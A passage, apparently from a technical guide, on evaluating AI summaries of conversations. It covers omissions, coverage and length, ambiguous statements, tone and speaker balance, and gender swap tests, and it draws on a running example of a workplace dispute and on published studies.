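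In one chat, Adam and Karen worry that their friend May might be depressed, and Karen plans to ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. The machine summary said that May "is depressed" and that Karen would call "her friend". It left out the friend's profession, and by leaving out the worry, it presented May's depression as a fact.

At least 70% of the summaries by pre-trained models had an omission, and for meetings the figure was almost 90%. The models, including BART and T5, predate today's LLMs, so these rates are out of date. The omitted lines came from all parts of the conversations, whereas the turns that Ramnath and colleagues found missing from newer summaries tended to come from the middle. The method also can't detect an omission if the human summary leaves out the same information. If that summary had left out Ana's lost sleep, the software could not have marked line 5 as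 omitted.

Zou and colleagues then trained models to find the omitted lines without seeing the human summary. The best model reached an F1 score of about 50%, but only 41% on meetings. F1 combines the share of flagged lines that are real omissions with the share of real omissions that the model flags. Meetings were harder partly because only 8% of their lines were omissions. Omissions were also harder to find in better summaries.

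Newer LLMs leave out less, but meetings are still difficult to summarize fully. OmniCSEval measures coverage, which Zhou and colleagues call completeness, as the share of key facts that a summary contains. The table compares two of the 28 models tested.

| Conversation | GPT-4o coverage (%) | GPT-5 coverage (%) | GPT-4o faithfulness (%) | GPT-5 faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 36.5 | 80.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
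| Medical visits | 73.7 | 91.2 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Customer service | 80.2 | 91.1 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Everyday chats | 74.1 | 81.8 | 93.9 | 93.1 |

When summarizing meetings, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were almost equally faithful, but GPT-4o left out nearly two thirds of the key facts and GPT-5 about a fifth. Models that reason before answering generally covered more without being more faithful. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had higher coverage than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 (71.7% against 60.1%) but slightly lower faithfulness (95.7% against 96.2%).

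These figures depend heavily on which facts one model selected as important. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the key facts and then reviewed its own list. The researchers accepted every fact it kept and checked only those it rejected. Two people judged the rejected facts and agreed moderately well (kappa = 0.60). Leaving out a detail that Gemini never proposed, such as a hesitant "I suppose", could not lower a summary's score.

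Karkehabadi and colleagues try to detect omissions without searching the summary for the missing fact. They change one fact in the transcript and measure how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. If the summary contains the fact, the probability should drop noticeably. For example, changing Ana's "I suppose" to "Definitely" should make Summary B, which quotes her, much less probable but have little effect on the probability of Summary A.

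Researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary had a fact removed or blurred. With each of four models, the method gave the incomplete summary a higher omission score than a complete one 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best entailment model. It worked less well on qualifications and the reasons for decisions, which matter more in a dispute, than on quantities. It also reacted to changes in wording that left the meaning intact, such as replacing "simple" with "straightforward". After the researchers corrected for this, the method's figure fell to between 59% and 62%. The method may help to choose summaries for human review, but it is too unreliable to decide whether a unit is missing.

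Summarisers may omit less if they list the facts before they write. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts facts from a meeting, scores their importance and arranges them by theme before drafting the summary. The system reduced the severity of both omissions and invented content by two points on an automatic five-point scale.

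### Comparing summaries of different lengths

A longer summary has room for more units, so a difference in coverage may reflect only a difference in length. Zhou and colleagues set no word limit, so some of GPT-5's lead could come from writing longer summaries. SAUCE avoids this problem by asking every model for 200 words. That leaves about ten words for each of 20 facts, which helps explain why SAUCE's coverage scores are low even for good transcripts.

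*ThreadSumm* (2026), on summaries of online discussions, shows how much length can affect scores. The paper's new system wrote 169 words on average, compared with 103 to 117 for the other four, and it scored highest on all three automatic metrics. When the researchers held all five systems to between 70 and 78 words, every score fell. The new system still ranked first on two metrics but dropped to fourth on SummaC, which measures whether the source supports the summary.

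Extra length has drawbacks. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) analysed 13,348 summaries scored for completeness and conciseness. Among the best summaries, conciseness fell by 1.0 or 1.8 points, depending on the scoring method, for each point gained in completeness. Longer summaries may also contain more errors. In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), average factual consistency fell from 0.486 to 0.281 as summaries grew from 50 to 150 tokens (words or parts of words). Scores meant to reflect human judgment rose from 4.28 to 4.51 over the same range, so readers might prefer longer summaries even if they contain more errors.

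An evaluator should therefore give all summarisers the same word limit and check that they keep to it. If a product does not allow this, the evaluator can report the word count beside each coverage score. Testing two or three limits also helps, because the summariser that covers the most in 200 words may not cover the most in 50.

Summary B has perfect coverage but uses 70 words to Summary A's 15, so comparing them directly is unfair. Still, Summary A could have scored higher at the same length. Another 15-word summary could read: "Ana reported not sleeping before certain meetings. Ben apologised 'if it came across that way'." This would be a poor record of the complaint, because it leaves out the accusation, the denial and Ana's hesitation. But it scores 5 of 12 under strict matching, compared with Summary A's zero, and the personnel officer would learn about the lost sleep.

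## Scoring statements with more than one reasonable reading

If a summary reports Ana's "I suppose" as "Ana agreed", a rater must decide what she meant before marking the statement as supported or unsupported. Two careful raters can decide differently without either making a mistake. Their yes-or-no labels then record how each of them read Ana's reply, although the labels appear to measure the summary's faithfulness.

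### What a yes-or-no label hides

Instructions for LLM judges often handle doubt crudely. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* allows only a 0 or a 1 and includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". A debatable reading such as "Ana agreed" would probably get the same 0 as a clear error such as "Ana resigned". Malin and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 for dialogue summaries, with 3 for ambiguity. This avoids a forced choice, but once the scores are averaged, an ambiguous statement looks the same as a half-correct one. Ramnath and colleagues count the misinterpretation of an ambiguous phrase as an error, which works only if the evaluator knows the correct interpretation.

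Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show what a forced choice loses. They compare it with a *response set*, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Suppose ten raters check "Ana agreed", and three of them choose "supported". Let a be the share of raters who find only "supported" reasonable, c the share who find both answers reasonable, and f the fraction of that undecided group who pick "supported" when they have to choose. Then:

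Share choosing "supported" = a + f × c

The result of 0.3 could mean that the raters firmly disagree (a = 0.3, c = 0) or that most of them think the point is open (a = 0, c = 0.6, f = 0.5). Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish such cases, even if the raters never make a mistake. They propose adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both other answers seem reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three ratings without it.

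The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. An evaluator who forces raters to choose one answer may therefore select the wrong judge as well as get the wrong score.

### Where the doubt comes from

Ana's "I suppose" is ambiguous in the source, but a summariser can also create ambiguity that the source does not have. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent et al., 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel was responding to his comments on climate change and to Brexit itself. The summary is faithful under only one of these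 readings.

Vagueness is a related problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes words with several meanings, such as "harmful" (physically, emotionally or to someone's reputation), from words with one meaning but no clear cutoff, such as "tall". "Ana was upset" is vague in the same way as "tall", so raters may agree on what "upset" means and still disagree about whether losing sleep is enough to count.

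Ambiguity in a summary can come from the summariser, who can fix it, or from a speaker, in which case the summariser can only report it. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied both kinds in summaries of short stories. One summary, for example, mentions aliens where the story has only "strange figure(s)". The paper sorts ambiguous claims into four types: loose wording, a small assumed detail, a skipped cause, and an explicit statement of something the author only implied. The last type was the rarest, so most of the ambiguity came from the summariser. Quarrels may be different, since people in them often have reasons to be unclear. Human summarisers had the same trouble as LLMs. Three annotators gave the same verdict on 76% of claims in human-written summaries and 73% in LLM-written ones, and the difference was not significant.

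Subbiah and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite any claim it flagged as ambiguous. All three annotators agreed on 57% of the rewritten claims, compared with 36% of the originals. The amount of rewriting can serve as a score, since a clear claim needs none. For example, a model might rewrite "both agreed the matter was closed" as "Ana said 'I suppose', and Ben said they were agreed". But a majority of annotators judged only 20% of the original claims faithful, compared with 89% of the rewrites, so the model was also correcting plain errors, and the score doesn't distinguish ambiguous claims from wrong ones.

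Some statements are clear but need outside knowledge to verify. Line 5 supports "Ana reported a common symptom of stress" only if the reader knows that stress often causes poor sleep. Even with that knowledge, line 5 does not support "Ana is suffering from stress."

### VeriGray

VeriGray, the October 2025 benchmark from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, gives these cases their own labels. The examples below are invented.

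| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The source entails the sentence and contains an equivalent of each event, relation or state in it | "Ana said Ben had told the whole team she was unreliable." |
| Implicitly-Supported | The source entails the sentence without stating it | "Ana and Ben gave different accounts of his remark." |
| Out-Dependent | The source entails the sentence only with outside knowledge | "Ana reported a common symptom of stress." |
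| Ambiguous | Different interpretations lead to different labels | "Ana agreed to leave it there." |
| Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports the sentence, but the source does not contradict it | "Ana asked for a new manager." |
| Contradicting | The source contradicts the sentence | "Ana said she sleeps well before the meetings." |
| No-Fact | The sentence has no factual content | "Would you like more detail?" |

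A sentence is Out-Dependent if the document alone does not entail it, but the document and outside knowledge together do. For an Ambiguous sentence, annotators record the label for each interpretation, such as "Explicitly-Supported / Fabricated", so the evaluator can see how the choice of interpretation affects the label.

Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, and the second reviewed each label. They had to cite a web page for every Out-Dependent label and evidence from the source for every unfaithful one. Five LLM judges then checked all labels except Ambiguous and Out-Dependent, and the students reconsidered any label that any judge disputed.

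About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful (Fabricated or Contradicting), compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so how an evaluator scores unclear sentences could affect GPT-5's result more than its actual errors do. Across all the models, 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and its rate also depends on the documents it summarises. Vectara, whose summarising prompt VeriGray borrowed, has introduced a harder test for models of GPT-5's generation.

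Every LLM tested also missed most of the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. With the unclear sentences removed, GPT-5 told faithful sentences from unfaithful ones with a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, or 83.6% when it could consult the web pages the students had collected. GPT-5 usually labelled Out-Dependent sentences as supported, possibly because it failed to detect that it was relying on its own knowledge. The web pages made its Out-Dependent labels more precise but did not help it find more of those sentences. A judge like this could label "a common symptom of stress" as supported even though nobody in the conversation mentioned stress. The evaluator should therefore count such statements separately and ask a person to name the outside fact each one needs.

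VeriGray's low rate of ambiguity is weak evidence of how often summaries of disputes are ambiguous. VeriGray excludes documents that contradict themselves, and a transcript of a quarrel usually does. It also allows a summary to state a quotation as fact if the source names the person quoted. Under that rule, "Ben told the whole team Ana was unreliable" would pass because the transcript names Ana as the source of the claim, although stating her claim as fact is a clear case of viewpoint distortion.

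### A debate between judges

The rate was much higher for meetings. Linguists working with Koupaee and colleagues examined 770 sentences from summaries of council meetings, and 131 of them (17%) had a final label of ambiguous. Part of the difference from VeriGray comes from how ambiguity is defined, because Koupaee and colleagues include deductions and common-sense inferences that make a sentence hard to check. Their taxonomy has 16 types of ambiguity, with 15 sorted into three groups and one for anything else.

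| Group | Types include | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | Deduction; inference from common sense or from values | "The meetings are harming Ana's health." |
| Meaning | Words or sentence structures with two meanings; vagueness; heavy paraphrase | "Ana said Ben had criticised her before the team." |
| Context | Lost qualifications; separate points merged into one | "Ben said he was sorry." |

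In the second example, "before" could mean "in front of" or "earlier than". The third example leaves out Ben's "if". Even with detailed definitions, the linguists agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.40. Kappa reached about 0.73 after two experts reviewed the answers and made the final decisions, so the higher figure does not measure how well people agree when they work alone.

The same paper, from February 2025, introduces a debate method called MADISSE. LLM judges often overlook errors in fluent text, but can explain an error once someone tells them that the summary is unfaithful. MADISSE takes advantage of this in three steps:

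1. Four copies of a model receive the source and the summary. Two start from the position that the summary is faithful and two from the position that it is not, whatever the truth.
2. The copies argue for up to three rounds. In each round, every copy reads the earlier arguments in shuffled order, then gives a verdict and its reasons. The debate ends early if all four agree.
3. If they still disagree, other copies read the final arguments and decide by majority vote.

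The table shows the balanced accuracy (%) of Llama 3 70B on whole summaries.

| Method | Council meetings | Broadcast interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 68.2 | 56.2 |
| Debate without assigned positions | 69.1 | 63.1 |
| Debate with assigned positions | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Three separate debates, all copies voting | 78.1 | 69.3 |

Much of the gain came from the assigned positions, particularly for meetings. The debate caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, some of them probably over ambiguous sentences. Llama 3 is an old model, and a current one may gain less.

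The arguments also help identify ambiguity, because a sentence probably has more than one reasonable reading if both sides produce sound arguments. A model that read the arguments and the taxonomy identified ambiguous sentences with a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 59.3% for the taxonomy alone. Asking a single LLM judge the same question 41 times and looking for split answers reached only 52.0%, barely better than chance, which suggests that a judge can answer consistently even when more than one answer is reasonable.

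Koupaee and colleagues suggest removing ambiguous sentences before scoring faithfulness, and agreement with human labels rose when they did. This makes sense for comparing judges, but in a complaint it would remove "Ana accepted" and "both agreed", the statements the personnel officer most needs checked. Scoring summaries of disputed conversations therefore requires a rule for such statements.

### Three ways to report "I suppose"

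A summary can leave an ambiguous statement open, choose one reading and indicate that there are others, or choose one without indicating that there are others. Suppose ten raters listen to line 7. Six hear reluctant assent, meaning that Ana will stop talking about the matter but does not consider it settled. Three hear agreement that it is settled, and one hears a polite refusal.

A simple measure is the share of raters whose reading the statement leaves possible:

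Openness = Σpᵣkᵣ

Here pᵣ is the share of raters who hear reading r, and kᵣ is 1 if the statement allows that reading and 0 if it does not. "Both agreed the matter was closed" matches the reading of three of the ten raters, so it scores 0.3. Quoting "I suppose" allows all ten raters' readings and scores 1. "Ana replied" also scores 1, but it is useless because it leaves out the hesitancy of her reply, so the evaluator also has to check coverage.

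These scoring rules use a threshold of two raters in ten, which the evaluator should set before seeing any summaries:

- **Keeping it open** passes if the statement allows every reading that reaches the threshold and also keeps the content unit. "Ana replied 'I suppose'" passes.
- **Choosing and saying so** passes if the chosen reading reaches the threshold, the statement marks it as an interpretation, and the reader can see the original words. "Ana replied 'I suppose', apparently with reluctance" passes. The evaluator records that six of ten raters share the reading.
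- **Choosing silently** fails if the statement excludes any reading that reaches the threshold. "Ana reluctantly let the matter drop" fails because it excludes the three who heard agreement. "Both agreed" also fails, and its lower openness (0.3 against 0.6) marks it as the worse choice.

A threshold stops one careless rater from making every statement ambiguous, but it should not work as a vote on what Ana meant. The tenth rater's reading should count if something in the recording supports it, or if Ana herself says she was refusing.

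The figure of three in ten also depends on how the evaluator defines the readings and whether raters can mark more than one. If reluctant assent counts as agreement, "both agreed" matches nine raters. Suppose instead that the two readings stay separate, but five of the six raters who heard reluctant assent also consider full agreement reasonable. A response set would record both of their readings, and "both agreed" would be acceptable to eight of the ten. That summary would still leave out the reading most raters preferred. The evaluator should define readings that don't overlap and let raters mark more than one.

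A summary can use a hedge such as "perhaps" and still commit to one reading if the rest of it relies on that reading. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had become unusually cold. Of 72 answers, 9 preserved the uncertainty and 63 used cautious language but still favoured one interpretation. The test was strict, because an answer also failed if its advice assumed a particular reading. One author coded the answers, the team queried the models in March 2025, and the prompts asked for interpretations rather than summaries. But a summary could have the same fault, as in "Ana seemed to agree. Complaint resolved." The evaluator should score those two sentences together.

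*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that a model answering an unclear request give several answers and state the interpretation behind each. A summariser could similarly give more than one reading of the few utterances that matter most, for example, "Ana replied 'I suppose', which could mean that she agreed or that she did not want to argue."

### Is an open summary any use?

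One objection is that a summary is useless if it does not choose between readings. The personnel officer has to decide whether to act on Ana's complaint, and two quoted words do not settle that. Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise LLMs for choosing one meaning silently, but accept that models often have to choose to be helpful.

But a summary that leaves one reply open still gives the officer something to act on. From "Ana said 'I suppose', and Ben said they were agreed", the officer learns that only Ben declared the matter closed, and can ask Ana. Her answer would be more useful than a summariser's guess. If the officer cannot ask her, a summariser who openly chooses a reading and quotes her words gives the officer a usable answer and a way to question it.

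Not every unclear remark needs this treatment. Yuan and colleagues included a situation in their study only if its interpretations would lead to different understandings of the relationship or different next steps. The same test works for summaries. If Ana had said "I suppose" to an offer of coffee, "Ana accepted" would be an adequate summary.

A silent choice also becomes harder to undo over time because, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, an early interpretation can become the default once other documents repeat it. When a manager writes "both agreed", Ana knows whom to challenge, but if a model writes it, there may be no identifiable author. Speakers can also benefit from being unclear. Diplomats leave clauses open to interpretation so that states with different interests can sign the same text. Similarly, "I suppose" may have let Ana end an awkward conversation without giving in, and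 she would lose that benefit if the summary recorded that she agreed.

The objection is stronger against quoting routinely. A summary of an hour's meeting cannot quote every hesitation, and a written quotation loses the speaker's tone, which can change how it is read. The ten raters heard Ana's slow delivery, but the officer sees only her words and may take them as sulky or casual. An evaluator can test for this by showing the summary to ten new people and asking them the same question about Ana's reply. If eight of them see a refusal where only one of the original raters heard one, the quotation has changed the meaning even though it is exact, and the summary should add that she answered slowly.

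## Measuring slant in tone, emphasis and speaker balance

The third summary of Ana and Ben's conversation ("Ben said he was sorry. Ana said it was fine. Ben said they were agreed") can pass the statement check even though nobody in it sounds upset. To measure a slant like this, an evaluator has to compare the whole summary with the whole conversation.

### How BlindSpot works

BlindSpot, the framework that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues built for customer service calls, makes this comparison in four steps:

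1. Label every turn in the transcript. GPT-4o chooses the labels that depend on meaning, such as "negative" or "impolite", and a program works out simple ones, such as who is speaking.
2. Split the summary into single statements and label those too.
3. Calculate the share of turns, and the share of statements, that have each label.
4. Compare the two sets of shares.

The framework does this for 15 dimensions. Four concern content: names and numbers, topics, solutions, and repetition. Three concern structure: the part of the call a statement comes from, the length of turns, and the order of events. Two concern the speakers: how much of the summary each one gets and what the agent does. The other six are language complexity, hesitation, politeness, sentiment, changes in emotional strength and urgency.

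The *fidelity gap* measures the distance between the two sets of shares:

Fidelity gap = ½ × Σ|p − q|

Here p is a label's share of the turns, q is its share of the summary statements, and the sum runs over all labels in a dimension. A gap of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the transcript and the summary have no label in common. A gap of 0.2 means a fifth of the summary statements would need different labels to match the transcript.

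BlindSpot also calculates coverage, the share of the transcript's label types that appear at least once in the summary. The paper's abstract defines coverage as the share omitted, but its formula and results use the share kept. Coverage and the gap detect different faults. A summary that mentions a customer's anger once and praises the agent nine times may cover every label but have a large gap, while one that drops the only urgent request in a long call has a tiny gap but misses a label.

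### The tone of Summary A

Three labels (negative, neutral and positive) are enough for Ana and Ben's conversation. Line 1 (the accusation), line 3 ("Everyone knew who you meant") and line 5 (the lost sleep) are negative. Line 4 (Ben's apology) and line 8 (his "Good, so we're agreed") are positive, and the other three lines are neutral. Of Summary A's four statements, the one about calling Ana unreliable is negative and the other three are positive.

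| Tone | Turns | Share of turns | Statements in Summary A | Share of statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Neutral | 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Positive | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 1, so the fidelity gap is 0.5. Coverage is two labels out of three, or 67%. The summary is mostly positive, although the conversation was mostly negative or neutral.

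With so few statements, the score depends heavily on individual labels. The third summary has a gap of 0.75 if "Ana said it was fine" counts as positive. But BlindSpot's instructions list "fine" as an example of a neutral word, and labeling the statement neutral lowers the gap to 0.42, which is better than Summary A's. A four-statement summary also can't match the transcript's 3:3:2 ratio exactly, so its gap is at least 0.125. Evaluators should therefore compare gaps only between summaries of similar length.

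A more serious weakness is that the overall gap does not account for whose feelings the summary reports. Summary B has a gap of 0 if each of its eight statements gets the same label as the turn it reports. The gap would still be 0 if the names were swapped throughout, so that it said Ben lost sleep and Ana apologised.

Calculating the gap separately for each speaker solves this problem. Three of Ana's four turns are negative and one is neutral, but Summary A's two statements about what she did ("Ana accepted" and "both agreed") are positive. Her gap is therefore 1, the maximum, while Ben's is 0.5. Summary B with the names swapped has a gap of 0.75 for each speaker.

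A summary can score well on speaker balance and still misrepresent one of the speakers. Ana and Ben have four turns each, and she says 26 words to his 24. If "both agreed" counts as half a statement for each, Summary A gives Ben 2.5 statements and Ana 1.5, a speaker gap of 0.125. That is slightly better than the average in BlindSpot's tests, even though Summary A gets Ana's position wrong.

### Twenty models on 2,500 calls

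Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran BlindSpot on summaries of 2,500 real calls by 20 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The average fidelity gap was 0.268, and average coverage was 80.7%. GPT-4o, judging overall quality, gave the summaries an average of 4.64 out of 5. That average appears to leave out the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 2.07. Including it lowers the average to 4.51, which is still high for summaries that lost about a fifth of the label types.

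| Dimension | Average fidelity gap | Average coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.144 | 93 |
| Speaker | 0.148 | 98 |
| Hesitation | 0.184 | 69 |
| Sentiment | 0.193 | 83 |
| Politeness | 0.222 | 95 |
| Agent's actions | 0.476 | 67 |

The models consistently gave too much space to negative sentiment and the early part of the call, and too little to friendly remarks and instructions. The judge's scores were only weakly related to these faults. Giving nine of the models a prompt that listed the slants to avoid raised average coverage by 3.6 percentage points and reduced the average gap by 0.026, but it lowered the judge's average score by 0.28, so anyone relying on the judge would have rejected the improved prompt.

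The size of the gaps is less certain than the three decimal places suggest. An appendix table that should contain the same results gives an average sentiment gap of 0.50 instead of 0.193, and 19% coverage for urgency instead of 93%. The largest gap, 0.729 for the order of events, is also hard to interpret because the measure penalises missing events as well as reordered ones, and every summary leaves some events out. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take this gap to mean that models often change the order. Without the order-of-events dimension, the average gap is 0.24.

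The labels are fairly reliable. A trained reviewer checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labelled pairs and agreed with 93.7% of the labels, although people probably agree with a label more often when they see it first than when they choose their own before seeing it. Agreement was lower on subjective dimensions such as politeness.

All three researchers work for Observe.AI, a contact-centre software company. They chose the dimensions for their effect on business measures, such as whether a customer is likely to leave and how well an agent performed. The company has an interest in showing that ordinary quality scores miss something. This doesn't make the results wrong, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test on these calls because they are confidential.

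### Should a summary match the conversation's proportions?

The fidelity gap treats a summary as ideal when its proportions match the transcript's. This is practical because nobody has to decide in advance what matters. But how long people talk about something is a poor guide to its importance. Calls in the BlindSpot study averaged 317 turns, so a customer's single "I don't consent" would make up about 0.3% of an average call, and leaving it out of the summary would barely change the gap. A perfectly proportional summary would also have to include greetings and small talk, which a supervisor assessing an agent's manner might want but a manager handling a complaint wouldn't.

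Repetition causes a similar problem. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with product reviews. Two thirds are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the rest are negative and make four different points. A proportional summary has to repeat a positive point and leave out negative ones to keep the ratio. In a summary of a quarrel, keeping proportions this way would favor whoever repeats themselves most.

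Their alternative, *Equal Coverage*, requires the summary to be equally likely to cover a document from either side. An entailment model estimates the probability that each document supports each summary sentence. The score is the average difference between each side's probability and the overall one, so a lower score means a fairer summary. Li and colleagues had people judge 25 summaries on which Equal Coverage and the proportional measure gave conflicting results, and report that Equal Coverage fitted their definition of fairness better.

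They also scored 13 LLMs from 2024 or earlier for balance on reviews, tweets and news. On all five datasets, sentences picked at random from the sources scored at least as well as the best LLM. Random sentences would make a poor summary, so balance alone isn't enough. Random selection is still a useful baseline, because a summariser that is less balanced is adding its own slant.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a paper on political news, distinguishes two other ideals, giving every viewpoint equal space and giving each viewpoint space in proportion to its share of the sources. They conflict whenever one side says more. If Ana spoke for 45 minutes of an hour-long meeting and Ben for 15, a proportional summary would give Ana three times as much space as Ben, and an equal one would give them the same amount. Neither is always right, since Ana might have talked longer because she had more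 to report or because Ben refused to answer.

For a complaint, it makes more sense to compare how much of each speaker's required content the summary keeps. On the personnel officer's list, Ana's units (the accusation, the lost sleep and the hesitant reply) have a total weight of 7, and Ben's (the denial, the conditional apology and the proposal to end) have 5. Under lenient matching, Summary A keeps 2 of Ana's 7 (29%) and 3 of Ben's 5 (60%), so it favours Ben. Under strict matching, it keeps nothing from either speaker. The evaluator also has to report total coverage, because a summary that keeps none of the required content is useless but still scores as perfectly balanced.

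The direction of the tilt also matters. Suppose one summariser favours the manager in every complaint, while another favours the manager in half and the employee in the other half. Both could have the same average gap, but only the first would disadvantage employees as a group. Li and colleagues' second measure, *Coverage Parity*, detects this by averaging the differences with their plus and minus signs, so that opposite tilts cancel out. An organisation should check both measures, since a summariser that treats the two groups equally on average can still be unfair to an individual such as Ana.

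The fidelity gap is therefore most useful for finding summaries that a person should read, and for noticing a change when a supplier updates its model. A summary shouldn't pass or fail on the fidelity gap alone.

### Which way the tone shifts

A simpler test labels the overall tone of the source and of the summary. Alessa and colleagues used it on broadcast interviews and 1,000 reviews of electronic products. Averaged over the interviews, the reviews and all four models, the tone changed in 21.86% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral. No model switched the tone between positive and negative in more than 1% of the interviews or 4% of the reviews.

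A changed label does not always mean that the summary distorts the original. In one example, a review of a tablet computer begins with praise and ends with the disappointed customer returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative, but the summary mentions both the praise and the return, and many readers would call the original negative too.

Correcting a summary's tone can distort its emphasis. When Alessa and colleagues made Llama 3 8B less likely to choose negative words, the share of review summaries with a changed tone fell slightly, from 14.5% to 13.6%. But the share that favoured the beginning of the review over its middle rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

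The direction of the shift depends on the material. BlindSpot found too much negativity in call summaries, and Alessa and colleagues found that the most common shift in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. Summaries of life stories became more positive. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) studied 154 interviews in which Americans described the main chapters of their lives. The interviews were confidential, so the researchers could use only models they could run on their own secure computers: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model summarised every interview five times and listed the person's core values.

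The researchers used ROUGE and BERTScore to compare the summaries with the interviews in wording and meaning. They used word lists and embeddings to score how positive, powerful, warm or competent each text made the person sound. They also told the models the person's race and gender and checked whether the listed values changed.

For the psychological word lists, the change is:

Change = 2(s − t) ÷ (|s| + |t|)

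Here s is the average score of the five summaries and t is the score of the interview. If family words make up 2% of an interview and 4% of its summaries, the change is 2 × 2 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Summaries usually scored higher than the interviews, perhaps because they convey more content in fewer words, so the researchers looked for differences between groups of people.

Subbiah and colleagues found several differences by race and gender in how summaries portrayed people. Summaries made white men sound more positive and raised their apparent competence the most. All three models raised the apparent warmth of Black men. When the prompt stated race and gender, all three became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's values. Many of the differences were small, and Subbiah and colleagues accept that some of the models may still be good enough for practical use.

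Three psychology students who knew the interviews then read eight of them in full and rated the summaries. Their comments are more worrying than the scores. The summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the person's brother. Another interview's summary mentioned the murder of a father matter-of-factly. One woman had talked at length about being sexually abused as a child, but the summary didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models leave out the abuse. They conclude that the models give painful events too little weight and make people's lives sound more positive than the people themselves did.

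Eight interviews, each with two or three raters, are too few to show how common these omissions are. Because the students at first thought the summaries covered the whole interview rather than one part of it, the researchers discarded the answers to two questions about completeness and removed comments that didn't apply. The prompt may also have encouraged optimism by asking how the person finds meaning in life. The models are small, and larger ones might do better, although the students found more stereotypes in the two larger models' summaries than in the smallest model's.

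Giving the summariser information about emotion may improve its summaries. In *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* (2026), two small Llama models scored better on automatic metrics when their instructions included the emotions in the dialogue. The method has not yet been tested with human readers, and it depends on correct speaker labels.

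### Changing only the person's gender

In a *swap test*, the evaluator changes one detail of a conversation that should make no difference, such as a person's gender, and has both versions summarised. If the summaries differ consistently, the summariser is responding to that detail. The evaluator does not need to decide what proportions would be ideal.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with written care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman used Llama 3 to rewrite each record with the gender changed, and a program to check that the two versions matched sentence by sentence. Rickman left out records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, both released in 2024, and the older BART and T5 then summarised both versions at six length limits.

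Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in topics or word choice, but Gemma's did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as "unable to access the community", while the woman was described as able to manage her daily activities "despite" her poor mobility and memory. Rickman found very few invented diagnoses, so the differences came mainly from details Gemma left out of the women's summaries.

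Gemma's summaries of women also had a more positive tone, but they played down women's needs. This matters because councils allocate care according to need. Someone who looked only at the sentiment scores might wrongly conclude that the summaries favoured women.

The study also shows that sentiment scores can be unreliable. Rickman rejected one of three sentiment tools because it gave different scores to records that were identical except for gender. The two he kept hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.09. As summaries got longer, one tool rated them as more positive and the other as more negative. An evaluator should first run any sentiment tool on the swapped originals, then read some of the summaries with the largest differences.

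The records were short (200 to 500 words) and came from one area, and even the two newer models tested are now old. The result for Llama 3 doesn't show that later Llama models are free of gender bias, and other research that Rickman cites found more of it in Llama 3 on different texts. A swap test also can't detect a fault that affects both versions equally, such as a summariser always leaving out lost sleep.

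In the Ana and Ben example, the evaluator could swap the names and pronouns, so that a man makes the accusation, and compare how much of each speaker's content the summaries keep. Each version needs several runs, and the difference between the versions has to be larger than the difference between runs of the same version.

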